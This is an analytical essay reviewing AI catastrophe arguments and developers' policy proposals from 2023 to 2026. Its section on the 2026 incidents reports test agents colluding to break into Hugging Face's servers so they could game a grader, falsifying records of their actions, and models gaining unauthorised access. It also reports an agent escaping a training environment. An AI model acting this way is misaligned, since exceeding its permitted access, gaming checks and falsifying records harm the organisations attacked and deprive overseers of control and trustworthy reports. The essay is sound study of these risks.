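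As a simplified example of the counting, suppose an agent must choose one of ten states and stay there forever, and one of the ten is being switched off. If the states are randomly assigned ten different rewards, being switched off will have the highest reward only one time in ten. The other nine times, the agent does best by avoiding it.

Thorstad answers with an example he calls Dreamland, which replaces the single switched-off state with many harmless states that the agent can never leave, such as different ways of counting sheep. If there are 90 of these and nine other states, the same counting predicts that the agent will go to Dreamland 91% of the time. This would imply that developers could make AI safe by telling it about Dreamland. If that seems absurd because the 90 states are really all alike, then counting states is a poor way to predict behaviour. Developers also don't assign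 rewards at random. They train a model towards particular behaviour, and the theorem does not show how badly that is likely to go wrong.

Thorstad also thinks modern language models understand people too well to make the mistakes in the classic thought experiments. In one, by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, a superintelligent system told to cure cancer as fast as possible gives everyone tumours so that it can test more drugs. Thorstad put the idea to GPT-4o, by then far from the best model available, and it refused and gave sensible moral reasons. Narayanan and Kapoor add that a system that took its orders so literally would fail at ordinary jobs long before anyone gave it much power. They also think developers do not have to rely on a model having good goals, because they can monitor it and restrict what it can access.

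These are strong objections to the argument as it stood in 2023, but they assume that a model that can identify an action as wrong will not take it, and that developers' restrictions will hold. People could hardly test either assumption at the time.

### The incidents of 2026

Both assumptions failed at OpenAI in July 2026, when its agents broke into Hugging Face's servers. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes the incident. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on a test of hacking skill. It meant to keep them isolated from one another, and it had unintentionally given some of them impossible tasks. Roughly 1,200 agents found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face. They were mostly looking for clues about how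 an automated program would mark their work, so they could get a passing score without earning it.

The agents recognised in their written reasoning that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but over 90% of those active on the message board during the main phase quickly joined in. Some ran experiments that could ruin their own chance of passing but might give the others useful information. The agents also researched ways to falsify the records of their actions. Wijk and colleagues found small-scale falsification in about 7% of the records they checked.

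This incident makes GPT-4o's answer about the tumours much less reassuring. The agents could have given equally good reasons against hacking another company, but being able to do so made little difference to what they did. Still, they were trying to pass a test, and nothing in the investigation suggests that they wanted power over people. The incident doesn't support Thorstad's third claim, but it does support the second, that AI systems will pursue power as a means to other ends, if access to other people's computers counts as power.

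The investigators had six days at OpenAI and studied about a week of activity. OpenAI was allowed to remove confidential information from their report, but they said it removed nothing else important to their conclusions. They found that the incident was worse than earlier accounts had suggested. According to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026), people had previously believed only one or two agents were involved.

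The Decoder reports that METR has documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems during tests. In all four, the model's instructions said it was in a simulation without internet access, but the test had mistakenly been set up with real access. A model that trusted its instructions had reason to think the targets were fake, so these cases are better evidence of careless testing than of bad goals. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records of its models' activity and found no other case as serious.

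Developers may also be getting better at aligning their models. OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra as better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models in the Hugging Face attack, and better at staying within the limits of its task. But Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, warns that it is hard to tell whether a company's training has improved a model's behaviour or only taught it to do well on tests, which the agents in July were also trying to do.

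### Safe because aligned, or safe because weak

The most detailed public attempt to show that a leading company's models are safe is Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August. Its section on misalignment argues that the models are unlikely to have strong abilities that Anthropic doesn't know about, that the misalignment it does know about should do little harm, and that severe misalignment it has missed is very unlikely. It also argues that if a model did attempt something catastrophic, there is a fair chance that monitoring and other safeguards would prevent it. Anthropic concluded that the risk was "low". Six months earlier, it had rated the risk "very low", according to a summary on the blog ai.rud.is, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

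Three METR researchers reviewed this section in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). They agreed as a best guess that the risk was low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave much less credit to Anthropic's training and safeguards. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would have revealed a higher risk if there had been one. Their review was fairly light and relied on the internal version of Anthropic's report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it removed nothing.

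If models are safe because their goals are good, they may stay safe as they improve, but if they are safe because they are weak, that protection will disappear as they become more capable, and the first premise is that they will.

In 2023, much of the evidence for the second premise came from toy systems. One simulated agent, rewarded for seeing few dry tomato plants, put a bucket over its head. Leading models have since knowingly broken rules on a large scale, so the claim that developers cannot reliably make capable models do what they intend is no longer speculation. Whether a more capable model would seek control over humanity is still a guess, and Thorstad's objection to that step still holds.

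### Biological weapons: a prediction with a date

Most of the 2023 warnings about mass harm were too vague to check, but Amodei gave a specific danger and a period in his testimony. He said that some steps in making a biological weapon require specialised knowledge that nobody can find on Google or in a textbook, and that the models of 2023 could supply some of it, "incompletely and unreliably". He saw a substantial risk that within two to three years (July 2025 to July 2026), models would "fill in all the missing pieces" if developers did not put suitable guardrails in place. He said this would give many more people the technical ability to carry out a large-scale attack.

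Amodei's warning is a forecast of what would happen if companies did nothing, but the condition about guardrails is easy to overlook. At the hearing, as Fox News quoted him, he went straight from the missing pieces to the attacks. Without the condition, his sentence sounds like a forecast of what will happen.

Amodei based the prediction on a six-month study by Anthropic and outside biosecurity experts. According to a company blog post from the same week, the work took more than 150 hours, or about six hours a week. He described the results only in very general terms, published no measured trend, and offered senators a private briefing. The secrecy was reasonable, since the details might have helped an attacker, but it prevented outsiders from checking the findings or what he called a "straightforward extrapolation" from them.

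The companies' own assessments changed almost exactly when he had said they might. In May 2025, 22 months after the hearing, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with protections it calls AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), including filters against dangerous requests and stronger security against theft of the model. Anthropic designed these protections for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make or obtain weapons of mass destruction. In July 2025, OpenAI rated its new ChatGPT agent "High" in biology, a rating meant for models that could help a novice cause severe biological harm, and added its own safeguards.

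Both decisions were precautions, taken because the companies could not show that their models were safe. Anthropic had not established that Claude Opus 4 had reached the threshold, but it could no longer rule this out, as it had done with earlier models. OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that its agent could help a novice in this way.

Uplift studies test the danger more directly by comparing people who have an AI model with people who have only the internet. Mouton, Lucas and Guest of the research organisation RAND published one in January 2024, and OpenAI published another the same month. Anthropic ran a small trial before releasing Claude Opus 4. In the most realistic study, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), Hong and colleagues put 153 novices in a real laboratory for eight weeks.

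| Study | Models tested | What participants did | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAND, 2024 | Models from 2023 | Planned a biological attack | No significant difference in how workable the plans were |
| OpenAI, 2024 | GPT-4 | Answered questions about making a biological threat | Experts with AI scored 0.88 points higher out of 10, which was not statistically significant |
| Anthropic, 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | Wrote a plan for acquiring a weapon | Average score of 63% with AI, 25% without |
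| Hong and colleagues, 2026 | Models from mid-2025 | Carried out laboratory procedures | 5.2% completed the core tasks with AI, 6.6% without |

The two studies from 2024 fit Amodei's view that the models of 2023 were unreliable. The later two tested different things, writing and hands-on lab work, so their apparently contradictory results can both be true. A model can greatly improve a plan without giving a beginner the skill to keep cells alive in a dish.

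The laboratory result is also less conclusive than it looks. The percentages represent only four participants who finished with AI and five who finished without it, far too few to detect a moderate effect. On individual tasks, people with AI tended to get further. Hong and colleagues' best estimate was that AI made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74, which would mean AI made success less likely, to 2.6. The study tested novices, so it provides little evidence about what a trained biologist might do with the same help.

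Anthropic has since reported more worrying results. In a reply to a critic, which Mowshowitz (2026) reproduced in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Amodei wrote that the company had seen concerning results in uplift trials and had blocked possible attempts to use its models for biological weapons. Its guardrails have not always worked. According to the ai.rud.is summary, Anthropic's August report disclosed a gap in one of its filters that had gone unnoticed for eleven months, and the company therefore raised its estimate of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons, though not above "low".

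Amodei correctly predicted, when many people thought chatbots were toys, that models would become worrying in biology at about this time. The published studies do not show that models have filled in all the missing pieces, but that doesn't prove him wrong, because he was predicting what would happen without guardrails and the leading companies had added them. His prediction is nearly impossible to refute as long as companies keep adding guardrails in response to it.

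### What models can do to computer networks

Amodei suspected in 2023 that models could be misused for hacking in a similar way, though there was little evidence of this at the time. The evidence for hacking is now much better than for biology, partly because researchers can let a model attack a simulated network without endangering anyone.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) spent five months building such a network, called Zero Energy, with a security company. The National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), the network has strong security and, unlike the institute's first simulated company network, no deliberately planted way in. The table uses figures from Constantin (2026), *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours*.

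| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | | |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded twelve times in a row. A model with a 78% success rate would do that in only about one of every 20 sets of twelve attempts, so Astra's true success rate on this network is very probably higher than 78%. Its fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. AISI thinks the results support OpenAI's decision to rate both models "Critical" for hacking, the top level in the company's safety framework.

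But conditions favoured the attacker. AISI tested the models with their safeguards switched off, nobody was defending the network, and a setup mistake gave the models more initial access than AISI intended. Irregular, a security company that tests AI models, reported in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that the success rate on its hard challenges rose from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 39% for GPT-6 Astra, but neither model solved any in the top category, "Elite".

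Narayanan and Kapoor would add that defenders have the same tools. A software company can run a model on its own code and repair the weaknesses before criminals find them, and spam filters stop many fraudulent emails no matter how well an AI writes them. They therefore think the best place to fight misuse is often outside the model. Such defences work well where repairs are quick, as when a browser updates itself overnight. But a hospital or water company may run old software for years, and protecting people against a new biological virus takes longer than updating a browser.

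A network intrusion also falls far short of mass death. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) extrapolates from the Hugging Face attack to a more damaging one. Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months a similar group of agents, with equally poor goals but greater skill, could take over much of the internet by infecting computers and controlling them remotely, and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He wrote in September 2026, so this is another dated prediction, for March to September 2027. Even such an attack would be an economic disaster rather than an existential one, though Amodei expects the possible damage to keep growing if models become more powerful without the necessary guardrails.

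The third premise is therefore much stronger for hacking than it was in 2023, and somewhat stronger for biology. No one has shown in either field that a model can give its users, or itself, the means to kill millions of people.

### Whether competition leaves too little time

The fourth premise was perhaps the least controversial in 2023. Hendrycks and his colleagues had warned of the danger of a race, as had OpenAI, and Amodei cited the danger of leaving AI to America's adversaries as a reason to build it.

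Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that AI is special in this respect. Companies in many industries have been tempted to save money on safety, and regulators and customers have usually punished those that did. Among self-driving car companies, Waymo was careful and prospered, while Cruise lost its California permit after an accident in 2023 and later gave up its robotaxis. Customers likewise will not pay for an AI agent that breaks into other people's servers.

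The comparison works only if accidents start small. A car crash harms a few people, everyone can see whose car it was, and the company then has to change. If the first serious accident with a very capable model could be a catastrophe, customers and courts would react too late to prevent it. So far the AI industry has behaved more like the car industry than the warnings implied. Nobody was hurt in the Hugging Face attack, and Cotra notes that OpenAI and Anthropic both reported slowing down some of their training afterwards to make it safer, despite competition.

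It may have weakened the rules that companies set themselves. Mowshowitz quotes a criticism that the third version of Anthropic's safety policy dropped the company's promises to slow down or stop on its own if it could not show that the risk was acceptable. Amodei defended the change as necessary for flexibility. A company that has not promised to slow down has more flexibility, but outsiders have less reason to expect that it will.

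The evidence that time is short is clearer, whatever the cause. AISI worked on Zero Energy for five months, and the models passed the test on its first use. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, had "expected this range to hold for a lot longer". The institute had four days in November to test a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra, and OpenAI launched the model within about a week. Anthropic has a similar problem measuring how well its models can do AI research, because they now get nearly everything right on its best tests. If tests take longer to build than the models that make them useless, companies and governments will be judging new models with outdated tests.

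### How much rests on extrapolation

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith divided the argument that humans could lose control of AI into six steps. He estimated the probability of each by 2070, assuming that the earlier steps had come true. Thorstad uses a version of the same list.

| Step | Carlsmith's estimate |
|---|---|
| People can build powerful AI that pursues goals, at an affordable cost | 65% |
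| They have strong incentives to build it | 80% |
| It is much harder to build aligned systems than misaligned ones that still look attractive to use | 40% |
| Some misaligned systems seek power over people in harmful ways | 65% |
| This grows until humanity has lost all power | 40% |
| That is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

The estimates multiply to about 5%, and Carlsmith later raised his total to more than 10%. Splitting the argument into steps shows where people disagree, though it doesn't make the numbers more reliable. The progress of the last three years is mostly evidence about the first two steps. Even if both were now certain, the original 5% would rise only to about 10% with the other estimates unchanged.

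The incidents of 2026 are a reason to raise the estimate that alignment is hard. Raising it from 40% to 60% would make the total about 15%. But no experiment or accident has yet given direct evidence about whether such failures would grow until humanity lost all power. Someone who treats the first two steps as certain, puts the probability of that growth at 1% instead of 40%, and keeps the rest of the table gets a total of about 0.25%, close to the superforecasters' 2022 estimate.

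## What the developers asked for: licences, a pause, a slower pace

A warning is a claim about what might happen, while a request names something that somebody should do about it. Of two people who both put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 5%, one may want more safety research and the other a complete halt. The developers' warnings have stayed much the same since 2023, but their requests have changed several times. There have been five main kinds:

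- **Research priority** means putting more money and talent into making AI safe, while development continues. The extinction statement of May 2023 comes closest to this.
- **Licensing** means that a company needs a government's permission to build or release a model above some threshold, and can lose that permission.
- **An international agency** would inspect developers in many countries, as the International Atomic Energy Agency inspects nuclear sites.
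- **A pause** stops the training of models above some level, either for a fixed time or until the world meets some condition.
- **Pacing** lets development continue, but slowly enough for safety work to keep up.

### The open letter of March 2023

The best-known request came from outside the leading companies. The non-profit Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), dated eight days after GPT-4's release, called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It asked that the pause begin immediately, include all the key developers, and be public and verifiable. It also called on governments to impose a moratorium if the companies could not arrange this quickly. Under the proposal, existing products could stay on the market and other AI research could continue.

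During the pause, laboratories and independent experts were to write shared safety rules, and outside experts were to audit compliance. Any system that followed the rules had to be "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". The institute also wanted developers to help governments set up AI regulators, track large concentrations of computing power, make companies liable for harm and pay for safety research. These reforms did not strictly need a pause, and the institute did not expect them to be finished during one.

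Besides extinction, the institute asked whether people should let machines flood the media with propaganda or automate every job, and it objected to "unelected tech leaders" making such decisions. Altman had written for OpenAI a month earlier that, at some point, developers might need independent review before training new systems and might have to agree to limit the growth of computing power. The institute quoted this in support of its case and replied, "That point is now."

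Press coverage began a week after the letter's date, on 29 March, when Fortune (2023) reported more than 1,100 signatures, including Elon Musk's and Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak's. Mila, the research institute Bengio founded, announced in *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter* that he had signed too. He and Stuart Russell had also advised on the text. By 31 March the Future of Life Institute counted over 1,800 chief executives and 1,500 professors among the signatories, and the total number of signatures later reached 31,810. Someone had shared the letter on social media too early, and pranksters added false names before the institute tightened its checks. Some genuine signatories said they agreed with only part of the letter.

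Musk signed in the same month he founded his own AI company, xAI, which did not yet have a model. Emad Mostaque, whose company Stability AI made image generators, also signed. Altman, Hassabis and Amodei did not. Altman said at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in April that the letter lacked most of the technical detail about where a pause was needed. Google's Sundar Pichai said in a podcast interview that he could not see how a pause would work without governments. The Future of Life Institute suspected that the leading companies would welcome a pause but feared losing ground to one another. If so, each wanted to stop only if the others did too, which is a reason for collective rules. Two months after the letter, Altman, Hassabis and Amodei signed the extinction statement, which did not require them to pause any work.

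### The case for a pause

A pause lowers the risk only if people use the time well and someone can check that the developers have stopped. It could raise the risk if less careful rivals take the lead, or if the delayed progress arrives all at once afterwards.

The Future of Life Institute mainly hoped that companies would use the six months to agree on how to proceed more safely. Amodei later wrote that the idea had made little sense in 2023 because there was nothing useful to do with the extra time. He argued that the models of that period could not act coherently in the world or carry out significant deception or cyberattacks, so slowing down to study their alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks researchers can learn a great deal from today's models about what goes wrong, and that even an extra year or two before models reach critical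 levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

This is a good objection to a pause for alignment research. GPT-4 had lied to a worker once, but researchers had nothing like the Hugging Face attack to investigate. It is a much weaker objection to a pause meant to give governments time to regulate, because setting up a regulator takes years and does not require a misbehaving model. Amodei makes this point himself in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026), complaining that AI can go from a toy to something world-changing in the time Congress needs to act. But he also recalls that most policymakers still saw AI as an ordinary technology and that few saw a reason to interfere. Six months without a new model might have made them even less interested.

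The request's wording made compliance difficult to verify, since nobody can measure how powerful a model is before training it. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), published nine days after the letter's date, suggested using training compute instead. A company knows roughly how much compute it will use before training begins, and outsiders can look for the large data centres that such training needs. But OpenAI was keeping GPT-4's compute secret, so other developers could only guess the limit. Governments could have demanded the figure, though none yet had an institute for testing such models.

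The institute argued that six months was too short for rivals to catch up, and that nobody wins by building a system they cannot control. It was right about the six months, since Google and Anthropic did not release models comparable to GPT-4 until early 2024. The letter covered only systems more powerful than GPT-4, so both companies could have kept working towards that level during the pause. The gaps are smaller now. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports Amodei's estimate that the leading American companies are usually within a few months of one another, and that their lead over China seldom exceeds six to twelve months. A company that paused alone for six months today could easily lose its lead.

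It hardly matters who builds the next generation of models first if they will escape everyone's control. But if their owners will be able to control them, a dictatorship with the best models could be a disaster in its own right. Amodei takes that possibility seriously, which is one reason he still calls a complete stop undesirable.

The remaining objection is that a pause might only store up progress for later. Researchers could keep finding better training methods, and companies could keep buying chips. People in the field call this unused potential an overhang. Suppose models improve by one level a month and become dangerous at level 12. Without a limit, they get there in month 12. If a limit holds them at level 6 for six months, and developers then use everything they have saved up to reach level 12 within a month, the danger arrives in month 13. Safety researchers gain six months with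 level-6 models, but have only one month instead of six to study everything between level 6 and level 12.

That could be a bad trade if researchers can learn little about level-12 models from level-6 ones, as Amodei believes was true of GPT-4. But Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) point out in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* that an overhang makes a pause harmful only if the faster progress later does more damage than the extra time does good. The leap may never happen if the limit lasts or governments lift it gradually. Larsen et al. note that almost every way of slowing AI creates some overhang, and they would reduce it by also limiting research on better training methods. Such a limit would be much harder to police than one on large data centres, because researchers can share a good idea by email.

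A six-month pause in 2023 would probably not have changed much. Altman told the Senate in May that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and had no plans to start within six months, and the best models improved slowly for more than a year after GPT-4. The greatest benefit of a pause might have been to set a precedent. The institute pointed to the Asilomar conference of 1975, where biologists who had halted some of their own experiments agreed on safety rules for combining DNA from different organisms. But the biologists could name the experiments that worried them, and no biotechnology industry yet had billions of dollars at stake.

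In 2025 the institute made a stricter request, for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it could be done safely. More than 134,000 people have signed the request. Its conditions avoid an arbitrary six-month limit, although somebody would have to decide when scientists agreed.

### Licences and an international agency

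Altman made quite different proposals when he testified before a Senate subcommittee on 16 May 2023. Senator John Kennedy asked him for specific reforms, and he suggested three. A new agency would license any AI effort above a certain scale of capabilities, and could revoke the licence. The government would set safety standards, including tests of whether a model could copy itself and escape. Independent experts would audit models against those standards.

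Altman told the senators that a compute threshold would be the easiest to apply, but that a more accurate one would be based on capabilities, such as the ability to manipulate people's beliefs or help create new biological agents. He did not want the rules to burden small companies and open-source projects working below the threshold. Christina Montgomery of IBM, who testified beside him, preferred to regulate particular uses of AI according to their risks. Her approach works well for a program that screens job applicants, but less well for a general model, whose maker cannot foresee every use.

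A pause stops all developers for the same length of time, whether or not their models are safe, while a licensing agency would stop only those who failed its tests, for as long as they kept failing. Licensing seems fairer and more useful, but it depends on good tests. Such tests barely existed in 2023, and the best recent ones have become outdated almost as soon as they were ready.

Six days after the hearing, Altman, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and its then chief scientist Ilya Sutskever published *Governance of superintelligence*. They thought the world would eventually need an international agency like the one for nuclear energy, covering any project above a threshold of capability or computing power. It could inspect systems, require audits, test compliance with safety standards and restrict how companies used their models. Tracking computing power and energy use would help it find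 such projects. Companies could begin by following some of the rules voluntarily, and individual countries could then enforce them. They wanted the agency to deal with existential risk and let each country decide questions such as what an AI may say.

They also suggested that the leading developers might agree to limit how much capabilities grew each year. This was essentially pacing, more than three years before Amodei popularised the word. But they rejected stopping altogether. They thought it would take something like a global surveillance regime, and that even this might fail.

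By May 2025 Altman opposed requiring approval in advance, the central mechanism of the licensing he had earlier asked for. At a Senate Commerce Committee hearing about competition with China, Senator Ted Cruz asked how harmful it would be to copy Europe and require such approval, and Altman answered that it would be "disastrous". Two months later OpenAI rated its ChatGPT agent "High" in biology as a precaution. A defender could say that Altman had only ever wanted licences for much more powerful models. One of his own examples in 2023 was a model that could help to make new biological agents, which is a higher bar than the "High" rating, but the gap is too small for licensing to wait safely.

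### Amodei's proposal to slow down

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September 2026, Amodei gave two reasons for changing his mind about speed. AI had been advancing drastically faster since about that summer, mostly because it was helping to build its own successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. The Hugging Face attack had also persuaded him that equally misaligned but more capable agents could cause a catastrophe. By pacing he did not mean a halt to training. He meant that companies should take enough time to align and safeguard their models, and that outside evaluators should confirm that they had. He proposed three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

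1. Each leading company gives a team of outside evaluators permanent access similar to an employee's. They check that it keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and examine the training process as well as the finished models. Bank supervisors who work inside the banks are a precedent. Anthropic committed itself to this step at once, whatever its competitors did.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this needs government support, because rivals cannot legally make every kind of agreement with one another.
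3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, above all China, and take the difficulty of checking compliance seriously.

Altman quickly wrote that he agreed "we need to pace the frontier", and promised that OpenAI would give evaluators access too. Musk wrote, "Dario is right." Anthropic is a major customer of Musk's data centres, according to *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* (Berkowitz, 2026). Parekh reports that Hassabis and Microsoft's Satya Nadella also agreed within hours, while Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, did not. The investor Chamath Palihapitiya called the essay an argument for concentrating power in Anthropic.

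Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes serious harm more likely, but objects to letting the industry regulate itself, especially when led by a company that is winning the race. This objection to the first step is fair if companies choose and can dismiss their own inspectors, but it is less fair to the whole plan, because Amodei asked governments to make that step compulsory. Anthropic's head of public policy, Sarah Heck, also called for a national law that would require testing and let the government block the most advanced models if they proved unsafe. Altman had requested something close to this in 2023 and rejected it in 2025.

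At the end of November, Amodei (2026) set out five principles for such a law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Companies would have to assess the risks of their leading models and submit to testing and embedded evaluators. The law would also set capability thresholds that a developer could not pass without matching improvements in safety. The most notable addition would limit the speed of self-improvement by making a company wait before using a significantly more capable model to help build the next one. Amodei suggested a wait of 60 to 90 days for the law, while Anthropic voluntarily began with 14 days.

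The length of this wait matters a lot. Suppose each generation of models takes 90 days to build with the previous generation's help, plus the wait.

| Waiting period | Time per generation | Generations a year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90 days | 4.1 |
| 14 days | 104 days | 3.5 |
| 60 days | 150 days | 2.4 |
| 90 days | 180 days | 2.0 |

The real effect would probably be smaller, because researchers could keep using the older model in the meantime. So Anthropic's 14 days would hardly slow the process, whereas the proposed law might halve its speed.

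Anthropic has made other changes that look more expensive. It has delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve, and begun moving more than 100 technical staff into safety and security work. Amodei describes these steps as experiments rather than permanent commitments.

Anthropic is asking for a slower race while trying to stay ahead in it. Amodei argues that being ahead is the best way for Anthropic to pull its competitors towards good practice, but admits that it also speeds up the field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, welcomes much of the proposed law but thinks this strategy makes others race towards superintelligence as well as towards safety. He regards even Anthropic's safety standards as badly inadequate, so he doesn't think the strategy's influence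 on safety justifies speeding up the race.

### Limits on capability, and how to measure them

In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, Altman and Brockman proposed that developers agree on limits to how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved and people's abilities grew. To pass each one, a developer would have to show that it had sufficient safeguards. Altman and Brockman wrote that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future. They also disclosed that OpenAI had paused the training and testing of its most capable models in September, after an agent escaped from a closed training environment, and that the pause had significantly hurt its competitive position. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how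 much smarter than people AI can get* that they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that broke it.

They suggest measuring by perplexity, whose logarithm is a language model's loss. Pachocki had made a more detailed proposal a week earlier. He expects new transformative abilities once OpenAI's models reach a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70, at which point a model typically gives the right piece of text a probability of about one half. He doesn't know what the abilities will be. He wants developers to stop at an agreed limit until they reach a definite milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as a successor to today's programs for reading a model's written reasoning.

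That window may be close. Cotra and Denain (2026) found in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and has since fallen by about 0.156 a year. The model behind OpenAI's mathematical discoveries had a loss of 0.76. From there, loss would reach the window in about three years at the slower rate, or in five or six months at the faster one. An agreement that takes a year to negotiate could easily come too late.

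Kaplan replied for Anthropic on 4 December. He published the company's loss figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that loss misses much of what makes a model capable, that companies could manipulate it, and that a limit based on it would encourage them to rely more on reinforcement learning. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) points to an even wider gap than the one between GPT-4o and o1. The later reasoning model o3 has roughly the same loss as GPT-4o but scores 149 for capability against GPT-4o's 127, largely because of reinforcement learning.

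A company that had reached the limit could therefore keep making its models much stronger. Larsen and colleagues think existing pre-trained models may already be good enough to become superhuman AI researchers with further training alone. Encouraging companies to use reinforcement learning is also worrying in itself, because models learn to earn high marks at that stage, and the agents in the Hugging Face attack were trying to get a passing mark.

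The measure could be easy to game. A model that gives some text a probability of zero gets an infinite penalty if that text appears. Larsen and colleagues imagine a very capable model that never writes the letter Z. Its perplexity would be infinite, so it would satisfy any limit. An auditor would notice this trick at once, but subtler ones might be hard to tell from ordinary design choices.

Even honest companies could not compare their loss figures directly. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, notes that Anthropic's models divide words into more tokens than OpenAI's do. Suppose two models both give a word a probability of 0.25. If the first treats the word as one token, its loss is −ln 0.25, or about 1.39. If the second splits it into two tokens and gives each a probability of 0.5, its loss is only about 0.69 per token, although it predicted the word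 no better. Measuring loss per word or per character on the same text would remove this problem, and Larsen and colleagues expect that a third party could make a shared test fairly easily.

Pachocki had acknowledged several of these weaknesses and proposed using perplexity alongside other measurements, so Kaplan's objections apply mainly to using it alone. Larsen and colleagues similarly think the limit would be better than nothing if an independent body enforced it, but that it would have to cover later training to last. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* suggests watching three other things: how much AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee AI's actions, and how companies divide their computing power. These relate more closely to Amodei's worry about self-improvement, but nobody can combine them into a single number.

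### Who would have to act, and who would check

The table compares the requests, leaving aside OpenAI's and Anthropic's voluntary steps.

| Request | Who must act | What they would measure | Who would check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, March 2023 | All laboratories, or governments if they refuse | Power compared with GPT-4, perhaps by training compute | Outside experts for the safety rules; nobody named for the pause |
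| Altman's testimony, May 2023 | The US government | Capability or compute | A licensing agency and independent auditors |
| *Governance of superintelligence*, May 2023 | Governments and leading developers | Capability, compute and energy use | An international agency |
| Extinction statement, May 2023 | Everyone | Nothing | Nobody |
| Amodei's essays, September and November 2026 | Companies, democratic governments, then authoritarian ones | Safety practices, risks and capability | Embedded evaluators, and government or licensed testers |
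| Altman and Brockman, November 2026 | Leading developers | Perplexity and other measures | Not specified |

The 2023 requests gave more detail about institutions than the 2026 ones, which give more about what to measure, partly because there is now more to measure. But measurements cannot stop anyone unless an institution can act on them, and Altman and Brockman's proposal is weaker on enforcement than the licensing agency Altman described in 2023. Amodei's proposed law combines measurement and enforcement best, because inspectors would see the training itself and the government could block a dangerous model even before its release.

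Inspectors also need to be able to tell others what they find. Anthropic removed most of the best evidence from METR's assessment of its research because that evidence might help other developers move faster. This is sensible if the aim is to slow the race, but it leaves the public relying on METR's conclusions. A regulator with legal access to the full evidence could check those conclusions without publishing the secrets.

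## Whether a developer's warning is evidence of danger

Outsiders can see little of the evidence, so they have to decide how far to trust developers' warnings. A simple argument for trusting them is that developers know their models better than anyone else does and see new ones before the public. Developers also profit from public confidence, and companies rarely frighten people about their own products. Tobacco companies, for example, denied for decades that cigarettes cause cancer. By this argument, a company that warns that its product might lead to human extinction has probably seen something alarming.

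American courts reason in a similar way. They generally exclude hearsay, but if the speaker cannot testify, they may admit a statement so damaging to the speaker that a reasonable person would have made it only if they believed it. This rule tests whether the speaker was sincere, and a sincere speaker can still be wrong. It is also unclear whether AI companies damage themselves by giving warnings.

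### Why a company might warn without evidence

The Los Angeles Times' *Prominent AI leaders warn of ‘risk of extinction’ from new technology* (2023) quotes Times columnist Brian Merchant, who argued that "apocalyptic doomsaying" was good marketing for an executive like Altman because it made AI sound powerful. Warning of danger wouldn't help sell cigarettes, because causing cancer doesn't make them better, but much of what would make an AI model dangerous also makes it useful. A model that could outwit every government could presumably also do a company's accounts, so an investor may take the warning as a sign that the technology will be valuable.

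The investor Marc Andreessen suspected that vanity as well as greed lay behind developers' warnings. In an essay that his firm a16z published in June 2023, he quoted the mathematician John von Neumann on Robert Oppenheimer's guilt over the atomic bomb: "Some people confess guilt to claim credit for the sin."

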